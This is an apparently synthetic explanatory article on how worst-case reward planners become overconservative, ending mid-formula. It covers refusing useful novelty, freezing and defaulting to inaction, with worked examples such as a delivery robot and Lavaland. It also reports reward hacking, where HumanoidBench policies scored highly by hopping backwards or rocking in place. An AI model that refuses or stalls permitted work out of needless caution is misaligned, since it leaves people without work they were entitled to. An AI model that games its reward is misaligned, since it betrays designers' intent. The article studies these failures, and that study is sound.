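# Overconservatism and inaction in agents that plan for the worst-case reward

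## What planning for the worst-case reward means

Planning for the worst-case reward is a way for an artificial agent to choose actions when it has imperfect information about the goal its designers had in mind. The agent considers a range of candidate goals, works out how badly each action could turn out under the least favourable of them, and takes the action whose worst case is least bad. Researchers proposed the method to guard against harms that nobody thought to forbid. Its main drawback is that it can make the agent too cautious, so that it may turn down good opportunities, stop in the middle of a task, or do nothing at all.

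### Reward functions and what they leave out

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, the goal is given by a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, higher for better. A trajectory is one complete course of events, such as the sequence of squares a robot crosses on its way to a door. Many planners describe a trajectory by its features, a list of quantities such as the number of steps on grass and the number on dirt. If $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of features of a trajectory $\xi$, and $w$ is a list of weights, one per feature, then the reward is $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight. If grass has a weight of −0.2, each step on grass lowers the reward by 0.2.

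Whoever supplies the weights can get them wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish the true reward function, which expresses what the designer prefers, from the proxy reward function, which the agent optimises. The agent has no direct access to the true reward function, so they model it as a random variable. The proxy only approximates the true reward, whether it is hand-written code or a neural network fitted to records of people choosing between two outcomes.

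Even rewards that specialists wrote with care can differ widely from what they wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. Of 67 learned policies (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions), nine earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural, though the raters were only two of the paper's authors. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand that scored about as well on walking and crawling by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. The reward's designers wanted walking, but their reward also gave high scores to behaviour that clearly isn't normal walking. In a simulated care task, a robot earned a good score for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more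 than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should treat its written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In the running example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects grass and dirt, chooses weights for them, and checks that the robot behaves well on a training map. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so whatever value her reward function gives it is an accident. A robot that follows the function literally will drive straight through the lava if that is the shorter way.

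Inverse reward design works backwards from Alice's weights to what she might have meant. Each possible list of true weights is a reward hypothesis, one candidate for the reward function she really intended. For each hypothesis the agent calculates how likely Alice would have been to write the proxy she did write, had that hypothesis been her real aim. The calculation assumes that she is a reasonably competent designer, who tends to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour on the training map:

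$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^{*}, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the proxy, $w^{*}$ is the hypothesis being evaluated, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training map. The expectation is over the trajectories that a robot following the proxy would produce on that map, and $\beta$ sets how competent the agent assumes Alice to be. The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives each reward hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these likelihoods to give the posterior, the probability the agent gives each hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

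The training map contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero on every training trajectory and its weight drops out of the formula. A hypothesis that gives lava a weight of −100 therefore explains Alice's proxy exactly as well as one that gives it 0 or +100. The weight on grass does affect the robot's route on the training map, so the posterior is fairly narrow for grass, but for lava it is as wide as the prior.

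Computing this posterior exactly would mean comparing Alice's proxy with every other proxy she could have written, and solving a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two shortcuts. One was to sample a limited number of alternative proxies. The other was to treat the behaviour the proxy produces on the training map as if it were a set of $\beta$ human demonstrations.

### From the posterior to a plan

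The obvious way for an agent to use a posterior is to pick the trajectory with the highest expected reward. With rewards of this form, the average of $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$ over the posterior equals the reward under the average weights. The agent therefore acts as though the mean reward function were its only one, and the spread of the posterior has no effect on its choice. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a follow-up in which designers write a separate proxy for each training environment, uses this method and notes the same equivalence.

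Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each dirt square it crosses. A short route crosses four dirt squares and one square of unfamiliar ground, and a long route crosses nine dirt squares. Three equally probable hypotheses value the unfamiliar square at −20, 0 and +20. Their mean is 0, so the expected reward is −4 for the short route and −9 for the long one. If the agent maximizes expected reward, it takes the short route, even though it has no information about the unfamiliar square. The expected rewards would be the same if the three values were −1, 0 and +1.

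An expected-reward planner avoids harms that its hypotheses mostly agree on. If most of them gave lava a negative reward, the mean would be negative and the robot would go round it. The planner is weaker when it meets something new, because its posterior over that thing's reward is the same as its prior. If the prior is centred on zero, the planner treats the new thing as neutral.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore turned to a rule that responds to the spread. The agent draws a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and computes

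$$\xi^{*} = \underset{\xi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The inner part finds the lowest reward that any sampled $w_i$ gives to a trajectory. The outer part picks the trajectory whose lowest reward is highest. This is the worst-case criterion, or maximin. (A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step of the trajectory.) In the invented example, the short route now scores −24 and the long route −9, so the robot makes the detour. With the narrower spread, the short route scores −5 and the robot takes it.

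The rule is still used in work such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which trains agents against the worst reward function in a set but builds the set differently. Its set contains every reward function that has a chosen degree of correlation with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng applied the method to simulated traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and a tomato-watering grid, and to training language models on human feedback. Their agents achieved better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and stayed competitive on the true reward.

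### What the Lavaland experiment found

The original test used Lavaland, a family of small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had lava on 5 percent of their squares. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that inferred a posterior over reward weights and planned for the worst weights sampled from it. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava square.

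In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each kind of ground, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that agreed on every square during training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The worst-case robots entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions. With the two sensors, they headed for the target that both sensors identified.

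Harder versions had no indicators. Instead, each square produced 50 raw numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the system had no label for lava. When the researchers fitted the proxy directly to the raw numbers, the results were similar to those of the simple versions. When they built it on top of a terrain classifier, every method did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

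These are early results on toy grids with linear reward functions, and no human designers took part. The measure counts only entries into lava, so a long detour would not worsen a robot's score.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback: the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. If Alice's training map contained no such pot, the posterior for its weight is as wide as the posterior for lava, and includes both very good and very bad values. Because the robot plans for the minimum, it ignores the good values. In the invented example, the value that one hypothesis gives the unfamiliar square could rise from +20 to +2,000 without changing the robot's route. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing this.

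### Three symptoms of too much caution

**Refusing useful novelty** means the agent avoids an unfamiliar option that its designers would have welcomed. The standard example is the pot of gold. The agent may otherwise work normally, and its designers may never learn what it passed over.

**Freezing** means that the agent stops, or makes pointless manoeuvres, because every way forward looks unacceptable. The name comes from robot navigation, where *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem: once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner rates all forward paths as unsafe and the robot halts. That robot is unsure where people will walk, while a worst-case reward planner is unsure what its designers value, but in both cases each path is unacceptable under at least one possibility. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman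 and Murphey, 2024) argues that a full stop is only the extreme, and that a self-driving car creeping across an intersection is a milder form. It cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not literally freeze until 0.55.

An agent that is unsure of its reward freezes because of paralysis, the condition in which every action other than the null action (doing nothing, or staying in the present state) fails the worst-case test. An action's vetoing hypothesis is the one under which it scores too low to pass. Different actions can have different vetoing hypotheses, so an agent can freeze even when no single hypothesis rules out every action other than the null action.

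**Preferring the null action** means that the agent ranks doing nothing above an action whose worst case the designers could have tolerated. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot choosing between two nearly equal paths. Each time it replans, waiting another moment rates slightly better than committing to either path, so it never moves. The null action is attractive because it avoids breaking anything. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company gains no benefit from having it, but the grid stays as people already run it.

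Keeping to a default can be the best choice in the worst case. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) proves this for planners that generate many candidate plans and rank them with a learned scorer. Once the scorer's errors vary across the plans as much as its scores do, no way of favouring some plans is guaranteed to do better than choosing each with equal probability, so the worst-case optimum is to keep the equal probabilities. This default is an active policy, but the same reasoning applies when the default is to do nothing.

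### Overconservatism and warranted caution

None of these symptoms proves a fault by itself, since a robot that halts at the edge of real lava is behaving correctly. Overconservatism is caution that gives up more value than it saves in expectation, judged by the designers' own stakes and probabilities. In the invented example, the detour scores 5 points less than crossing neutral ground. Suppose the designers see a 1 percent chance that the unfamiliar square would wreck the robot, which they count as a loss of 1,000 points, and otherwise consider the square neutral. The expected loss from crossing is 10 points, so the detour is worth making. If the worst they fear is damage worth 100 points, the expected loss is 1 point and the same detour is overconservative. A worst-case planner with the bad hypothesis in its sample detours in both cases, because its formula doesn't use the 1 percent probability.

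Economists and philosophers argued about this property long before engineers built it into robots. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi criticised the philosopher John Rawls for basing a theory of justice on maximin. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which requires a flight that might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it favours the bad job however small the chance of a crash. The example is an argument against maximin as a general rule of choice. It is a weaker argument when nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of disaster, as when a robot meets terrain its designers never considered.

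A cautious planner can also avoid the wrong things. *UBP2* (2026) presents a planner for simulated robot-arm tasks that learns from human preferences and gets a bonus for seeking out uncertain trajectories during training. The paper also tests reversing the sign of that bonus after training, so that the planner avoids whatever it is uncertain about. Success fell from 86.2 to 51.0 percent on one task, from 77.7 to 30.8 on another and from 36.4 to 6.4 on a third, but barely changed on a fourth. Some of these estimates are noisy. *UBP2* suggests that the uncertainty reflected what the planner had yet to explore and was a poor guide to what was dangerous. That explanation also applies to a maximin rule, although the test used a penalty on uncertainty instead.

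A planner can be both overconservative and unsafe. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) tested route planners in a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital, and scored needless detours separately from critical violations, such as driving through the spot where an infant sits on the floor. A planner that treated every marked region as something to avoid took a detour in 66.7 percent of the problems where none was right. It still crossed a critical region in 25 percent of the problems that contained one, because when it had to cross something, it couldn't tell a worker on a ladder from a wet floor. In another trial, the language model Claude Opus 5 assumed that a dry floor with a cleaning sign on it had a film of water too thin to see, and the robot took a route twice as long.

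## How the worst-case rule leads an agent to do nothing

A worst-case planner does nothing when the null action has the same score under every reward hypothesis and every other action scores lower than the null action under at least one. The null action then has the highest worst-case score, which is what the planner maximizes.

### The paralysis condition

Write $V(a,h)$ for the score of action $a$ under reward hypothesis $h$, $H$ for the finite set of hypotheses that the agent considers, and $a_0$ for the null action. Suppose that $V(a_0,h)=c$ for every $h$ in $H$. The agent is paralysed if

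$$\text{for every } a \neq a_0 \text{ there is an } h \in H \text{ such that } V(a,h) < c$$

The null action $a_0$ has a lowest score of $c$, and every other action has a lowest score below $c$, so the worst-case criterion selects $a_0$. If some other action scored at least $c$ under every hypothesis, $a_0$ would no longer be the only possible choice.

The agent may reject different actions because of different hypotheses about the reward function. At most one of these hypotheses is true, so the agent's reasons for rejecting the actions cannot all be correct.

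Since maximin ignores probabilities, a hypothesis in $H$ with a probability of one in a million can rule out an action as easily as one with a probability of one half. The size of the shortfall doesn't matter either. Maximin ranks the null action above an action that falls 0.01 below $c$ under one hypothesis, even if that action would earn thousands of points under all the others.

### A robot with three options

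Suppose a delivery robot can stay where it is, take a familiar road, or cross an unfamiliar surface. It considers four reward hypotheses. Under h1, by far the most probable, the designers want a quick delivery and the new surface is a harmless shortcut. Under h2, the surface causes some wear that the designers would rather avoid. Under h3, it ruins the robot. Under h4, the shortcut is fine, but the designers would slightly prefer the robot to keep off the familiar road, perhaps because it disturbs residents.

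| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Expected value | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probability* | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | | |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known road | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3.95 | −1 |
| New surface | 10 | −2 | −100 | 10 | 6.96 | −100 |

The expected reward for taking the road is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95. The expected reward for crossing the surface is 0.90 × 10 − 0.07 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 = 6.96, so a planner that maximises expected reward crosses the surface. A worst-case planner stays because it compares only the lowest possible rewards, which are 0 for staying, −1 for the road and −100 for the surface.

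The robot has a defensible reason to avoid the surface. By the table's figures, choosing the road instead lowers the expected value by 3.01 points, but the 2 percent probability of h3 is a guess about untested ground. If that probability rose to about 4.7 percent and the probability of h1 fell by the same amount, the road would have the higher expected value. Designers who can't tell a 2 percent chance of losing the robot from a 5 percent chance have good reason to keep it off the surface.

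Refusing the road is much harder to defend, and is a case of overconservatism. Because of h4 alone, the robot gives up a 99 percent chance of gaining 4 points to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1. Staying would have the higher expected value only if the probability of h4 exceeded 80 percent, and no reasonable error in the estimate is that large.

Removing one hypothesis at a time shows which one keeps the robot from moving. Without h3 the lowest scores are 0, −1 and −2, and the robot still stays. Without h4 they are 0, 4 and −100, and the robot takes the road. The robot therefore stays because h4 gives an ordinary road a slightly negative score. h3 only keeps the robot off the surface, though someone investigating would probably notice it first because its −100 is the most alarming number in the table.

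The robot in *The Irrational Machine* stood still for a different reason. It was stuck between two nearly equal paths, and committing to either one carried a small penalty. Removing that penalty would get it moving, but the delivery robot would stay still even without one.

Choosing at random sometimes lets the agent act. Suppose one route scores 10 under one hypothesis and −1 under another, and a second route has these scores reversed. Each route is worse than staying under one hypothesis, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 4.5 under both. An agent that can randomise is paralysed only if the mixtures fail the test too. They fail in the road example, where the best mixture of the road and the surface takes the surface one time in 23. Its lowest expected score is about −0.52, which is still worse than staying.

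### When one hypothesis rules out every action

In other problems, a single hypothesis is enough to rule out every action. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study a policymaker who sets instruments, such as an interest rate, to bring several outcomes to their targets. The policymaker knows the targets but has only noisy estimates of the instruments' effects. A worst-case reward planner is instead uncertain about the value of actions, but the argument for inaction has the same form.

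Their simplest case with more than one target has a single instrument and two outcomes, each 1 unit away from where the policymaker wants it. One unit of the instrument moves the outcomes by $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If the policymaker sets the instrument to $a$, the loss is

$$(1-a\theta_1)^2 + (1-a\theta_2)^2$$

Doing nothing means setting $a=0$, which gives a loss of 2 whatever the effects are. If the instrument moves the two outcomes by equal amounts in opposite directions, so that $\theta_2=-\theta_1$, the loss is $2+2a^2\theta_1^2$, which is greater than 2 for any nonzero $a$. Unless the policymaker can rule out such effects, doing nothing has the smallest worst-case loss. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, with more than one target and under mild conditions, it is the only rule that achieves this minimum.

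A policymaker who cares only about the worst case should ignore the estimates, however precise, as long as they contain some noise. With a single target the result is weaker, because some rules that use the estimates have an equally good worst case. An instrument with one target may be useless, but it cannot help one target at the expense of another. Designers who want several things from an agent are closer to the case with several targets.

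The paper proposes that the policymaker act on the estimates, but respond less when they are noisy, rather than do nothing. With one instrument and normally distributed noise, the worst expected loss under this rule is at most about 10.4 percent higher than the loss from doing nothing. When the instrument is strong and well aligned with the targets, the loss falls close to zero. A policymaker who insists on the best worst-case guarantee gives up this large potential reduction to avoid a fairly small extra loss.

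### Why the zero point matters

In the road example, the robot rejects anything that could score below 0, so it matters where the 0 comes from. It wouldn't matter for an expected-reward planner, because adding the same list of features $\phi_0$ to every option changes every expected reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

A worst-case planner can respond differently. After the change, the score of a trajectory $\xi$ under weights $w$ is

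$$w^{\top}\big(\phi(\xi)+\phi_0\big) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi) + w^{\top}\phi_0$$

The last term is the same for every trajectory under a given hypothesis but differs between hypotheses. It can raise the scores under h1 and lower them under h2, which may change which hypothesis gives a trajectory its lowest score and therefore change the agent's choice.

The appendix to the inverse reward design paper demonstrates the problem using two actions with features $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract $\phi_2$ from both, so the second action's features are all zero and it scores 0 under every set of weights. The first action now scores $w^{\top}(\phi_1-\phi_2)$, which is its advantage over the second. Because the worst-case rule compares lowest scores, the agent takes the first action only if this advantage is positive under every set of weights in the sample. Otherwise, it takes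 the second. Subtracting $\phi_1$ instead would make the first action the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour clearly undesirable because the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary.

The same thing happens to the delivery robot. Making the known road the zero point means subtracting its score under each hypothesis from the scores of all three options. Staying then scores −4, −4, −4 and 1, the road scores 0 throughout, and the surface scores 6, −6, −104 and 11. The table gives the lowest scores for each choice of zero point.

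| Option set to zero | Stay | Known road | New surface | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | −1 | −100 | Stay |
| Known road | −4 | 0 | −104 | Known road |
| New surface | −10 | −11 | 0 | New surface |

In each row, the robot chooses whichever option the designer set to zero. The probabilities and the differences between the options under each hypothesis are the same in every row. An expected-reward planner would cross the surface in all three.

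Whoever builds the planner has to choose the zero point, because more evidence about the designers' aims would not reveal the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their posterior stays the same when every feature in the training environment shifts by a constant. In a case like this one, the choice of zero point determines what the robot does.

Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* describes an older version of this default in economics. His theory of choice under uncertainty drops the usual requirement that a person can rank every pair of options. It also assumes inertia, meaning that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. A worst-case planner that assigns the null action zero reward behaves similarly, since it acts only when acting beats the null action under every hypothesis. Bewley assumes inertia explicitly, but a robot's designer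 can introduce it without noticing through the way they encode the features.

An agent can avoid depending on the zero point by comparing options only within each hypothesis. Regan and Boutilier (2012) do this with minimax regret in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far its value falls short of the best policy's value under that function. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret across the possible reward functions is smallest. Adding a constant to every score under one hypothesis leaves regret unchanged, so the zero point doesn't affect the choice. Regan and Boutilier prefer this rule to maximin partly because maximin tends to produce conservative policies.

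The delivery robot would still stay where it is under minimax regret, because the largest regret is 10 for staying, 11 for the road and 104 for the surface. The figures for staying and the road both come from h4, under which the surface would earn 10 points, 10 more than staying and 11 more than the road. If the surface were not available, the largest regrets would be 4 for staying and 1 for the road, and the robot would drive. The robot therefore avoids the road only because the surface is available, even though it would never choose the surface. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that in their own problem, too, doing nothing is the only rule with the smallest worst-case regret once there are several targets and several instruments.

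### Why staying put becomes the default

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered several reference points, and the most direct was the robot's starting position. The designer sets all the features of the start state to zero. A robot that stays there collects zero features at every step, so its total reward is 0 under every sampled set of weights. This satisfies the first half of the paralysis condition by construction. To be better than staying, a trajectory that leaves the start state must have a total reward above 0 under every sampled set of weights.

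The paper presents this as an advantage. When the hypotheses conflict strongly about the current situation, the robot stays in place or tries to, which seems sensible when it knows very little about what the designer wants. But the robot also won't make an ordinary journey unless it is favorable under every hypothesis. Fixing the score at 0 also assumes that waiting is harmless under every hypothesis, which the designer may not have checked.

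The planner can be even more likely to stay if it looks for the worst weights separately at each step, because a different hypothesis can supply the low score each time. Suppose a route has two squares, which score −1 and 3 under one hypothesis and 3 and −1 under the other. The whole route earns 2 under either hypothesis, so a planner that takes the minimum over complete trajectories prefers it to staying. A planner that takes the minimum at each step gives both squares −1, for a total of −2, and stays, even though neither hypothesis gives the route that total.

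### A plausible bad story for every action

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an agent that trains inside a world model, a learned program that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. A component called the Adversary learns this model. The model must fit the data collected so far almost as well as the best available model does, and within that limit the Adversary makes the predicted rewards as low as it can. A looser limit makes the agent more pessimistic. If the Adversary can plausibly predict a bad outcome for every action, the agent can't act.

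An account is plausible here if it fits the past data to within the permitted margin. The accounts can differ from action to action, just as vetoing hypotheses can. Unlike in the road example, waiting is also an action, and there may be a plausible bad account of it too. The null action then has no guaranteed score.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that keeps its most probable world models, enough to cover a chosen share of its belief, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If every policy has the lowest possible worst-case value, 0, which the paper calls the zero condition, the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy, including waiting. The agent then hands the decision to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that chooses the action for it.

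The paper's safety proof also explains why models that predict bad outcomes are so easy to find. For any event $E$ that has never happened, we can construct a second model that matches the true model of the world exactly until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before $E$ can favour one model over the other, so the second keeps a fixed fraction of the true model's probability for as long as the agent doesn't trigger $E$. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include this second model, the worst-case value of triggering $E$ is 0. The argument applies to nearly any unprecedented event, including harmless ones, which is why it also protects against catastrophes that nobody thought to describe.

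Cohen gives the example of the idea that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. An agent that has never taken a ferry on a Tuesday has no observations that contradict this. Its only reason to reject the idea is that a model with this rule is more complicated than a model without it, and a very pessimistic agent may still include the more complicated model among those it considers. Cohen considers an agent hampered in this way a "graceful failure" because it causes no catastrophe.

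Experience can remove some of these objections. If the agent or its mentor takes the ferry on a Tuesday and the rewards continue, the agent discards the model that predicted zero reward forever. *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests adding data that shows which courses of action have turned out well. This works because the agent in Cohen's setting observes its rewards. Learning is harder for an agent that is uncertain about its designers' intentions, because it never observes the true reward. The delivery robot could drive the familiar road a thousand times without learning whether the designers minded. To discard h4, it needs information about their wishes, such as a correction or an answer to a question.

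Nor is the worst-case criterion the only way to arrive at this kind of refusal. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward but believes that something terrible is possible. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, while its model of the world also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ at every step from now on, its expected value is at most

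$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

The agent passes control to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, which must happen once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough. Unlike a maximin planner, this agent weighs probabilities, but the possible loss is so much larger than any possible gain that even a small probability of it can make the agent hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it can't take some harmless actions. For example, it may never reach an outcome that requires more skill than any of its mentors has.

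The more extreme the reward functions an agent considers, the more easily it finds an objection to every action. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) examines agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including some with arbitrarily large values. If the agent considers all of them, every policy's largest possible shortfall is infinite, so a worst-case planner cannot tell a good policy from a bad one. An earlier method avoids this by allowing only rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that this method can still be too conservative, and that nobody knows what bias the limit introduces.

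## How the range of hypotheses and the number of samples set the caution

A worst-case planner's caution depends on how wide a range of reward hypotheses it considers and, if it samples them, on how many samples it draws. Designers often choose both for other reasons, such as mathematical convenience or computing time, so they can make an agent very cautious without intending to.

### Adding a hypothesis

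When an agent adds a hypothesis $h'$ to its set $H$, the worst-case score of an action $a$ becomes

$$\min\Big(\min_{h\in H} V(a,h),\ V(a,h')\Big)$$

When designers add a hypothesis $h'$ to the set, an action's new worst-case score is the lower of its old worst-case score and its score under $h'$, so it can't be higher than the old one. If the null action scores $c$ under every hypothesis, its worst case stays at $c$. An action whose worst case was below $c$ is still below it, and one whose worst case wasn't may now fall below it. A paralysed agent therefore stays paralysed whatever hypotheses its designers add, even one under which acting would score very highly.

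With only h1 in its set of hypotheses, the delivery robot crosses the unfamiliar surface, which is worth 10. Adding h2 lowers the surface's worst case to −2, so the robot switches to the known road. Adding h3 lowers the surface's worst case to −100 but doesn't change the robot's choice. Adding h4 lowers the road's worst case to −1, so the robot doesn't move.

Adding hypotheses can make the robot more cautious but never less, provided the score of staying is fixed. Suppose it is not fixed, and the designers add a fifth hypothesis under which the parcel is urgent: staying scores −8, the road 4 and the surface 10. The worst cases are now −8 for staying, −1 for the road and −100 for the surface, so the robot takes the road. A designer who fixes the score of staying, the null action, at zero rules out every such hypothesis in advance.

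The agent's caution depends more on the spread of the hypotheses than on their number. With linear rewards, if a new hypothesis's weights are an average of weights already in the set, its score for every trajectory is the same average of the existing scores. An average is never below its lowest input, so the new hypothesis doesn't change any trajectory's worst-case score. One extreme hypothesis can stop the agent from acting, even though adding a thousand moderate ones can leave its behaviour unchanged.

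### The edge of the prior

Training leaves the posterior for unseen ground as wide as the prior, so the lowest weight the agent considers for such ground is the lowest the prior allows.

In the earlier example of two routes, the short one crosses four dirt squares and one unfamiliar square, and the long one crosses nine dirt squares. If each dirt square loses 1 point, the robot takes the short route only if the lowest weight it considers for the unfamiliar ground is above −5. It therefore takes the short route if the engineer lets every weight range from −4 to 4, and the long route if the range is −6 to 6. No amount of further training on grass and dirt would change either choice. The engineer may have picked the range only because it seemed wide enough.

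A normal prior has no lower bound, so it allows any negative weight, however improbable. A robot that planned for the true minimum would therefore reject every route that touches new terrain. A robot that works from samples avoids this only because a finite sample has a lowest weight, which tends to fall as the robot draws more samples.

Reward models that learn from human judgments have a similar gap, though nobody writes down a prior for them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) says that, away from the training data, the learned reward is "largely unconstrained by the data". In the paper's small grid world, single neural networks gave spuriously high rewards to unfamiliar situations, and new agents trained on those rewards failed. The failures disappeared with a reward model ensemble of five separately trained models, each predicting how a human would score an outcome.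 Learned rewards can presumably be spuriously low as well, and a worst-case planner will respond to the low ones.

### An objection to anything new

Cohen and Hutter's recipe, described earlier, produces an objection to almost any event $E$ that has never happened: a model $\mu_E$ that copies the true model $\mu$ until $E$ and pays nothing afterwards. Until $E$ happens, the probabilities of the two models stay in a fixed ratio:

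$$w(\mu_E \mid \text{history}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid \text{history}), \qquad c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}$$

Here $w$ is the probability the agent gives to a model, and $c_E$ is the ratio of the two probabilities before any evidence arrives.

The recipe works only if the agent's class of models contains $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for $\mu_E$ runs the program for $\mu$ and also checks at each step whether $E$ has happened. If the check takes little enough time and memory, the combined program stays within the limits and $\mu_E$ belongs to the class. The class therefore contains a vetoing hypothesis for every unprecedented act that a program can recognise with little computation, and Cohen and Hutter use this fact to prove their safety theorem.

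The harder $E$ is to describe, the less probability the vetoing hypothesis has. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program, an event that takes 10 extra bits to specify has a $c_E$ of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 has a $c_E$ of about one in a billion. According to an informal summary of the work, Cohen and Hutter's agent needs more pessimism to avoid a less simple event. But simplicity is a poor guide to danger. A moderately pessimistic agent may refuse a harmless novelty that takes a few words to describe, yet leave out the hypothesis that predicts a complicated catastrophe. Raising the pessimism enough to include that hypothesis also adds a vetoing hypothesis for every harmless novelty that is as simple as the catastrophe.

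A reward hypothesis can match the designers' proxy on everything in the training map and still assign a heavy loss to one thing the map lacked. A linear reward over four kinds of terrain allows few such hypotheses, because it can penalize only those four. If the designers add features so that the agent can represent more dangers, they also give it more reasons not to act.

In his summary, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act, and he doubts how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to make people confident of its safety. Some older evidence supports that doubt. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

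### How many samples to draw

An agent with a large or infinite set of hypotheses usually plans against a sample from its posterior. Suppose the delivery robot draws $N$ hypotheses independently from this posterior and applies the worst-case rule to them. The chance that it draws h4, which has a probability of 1 percent, at least once is $1-0.99^N$. That is about 10 percent for 10 samples, 63 percent for 100 and nearly 100 percent for 1,000.

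The robot stays put only if it draws h4, which rules out the road, and also h2 or h3, either of which rules out the surface. If it draws neither h2 nor h3, it crosses the surface. If it draws h2 or h3 but not h4, it takes the road. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

| Samples | Crosses the surface | Takes the road | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 56% | 5% |
| 25 | 9% | 71% | 20% |
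| 100 | under 0.1% | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The posterior is the same in every row. With 10 samples, the robot often crosses ground that has a 2 percent chance of ruining it, and with 1,000 it practically never leaves. It is most likely to take the road, which the earlier analysis favoured, at about 25 samples, and even then it does so only seven times in ten. An engineer with a faster computer might raise the count from 100 to 1,000 to improve accuracy and find that the robot no longer does its job.

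Drawing new samples during a journey makes stopping more likely. If the robot replanned 20 times in a journey, facing the same three options and drawing 10 new hypotheses each time, it would choose to stay at least once in about two journeys out of three. Keeping one sample for the whole journey avoids these intermittent stops, but the robot must then plan with whatever hypotheses that sample contains until the journey ends.

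The same thing happens when the posterior over an action's value is continuous. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use a standard approximation for the expected lowest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j\le N} X_j\Big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

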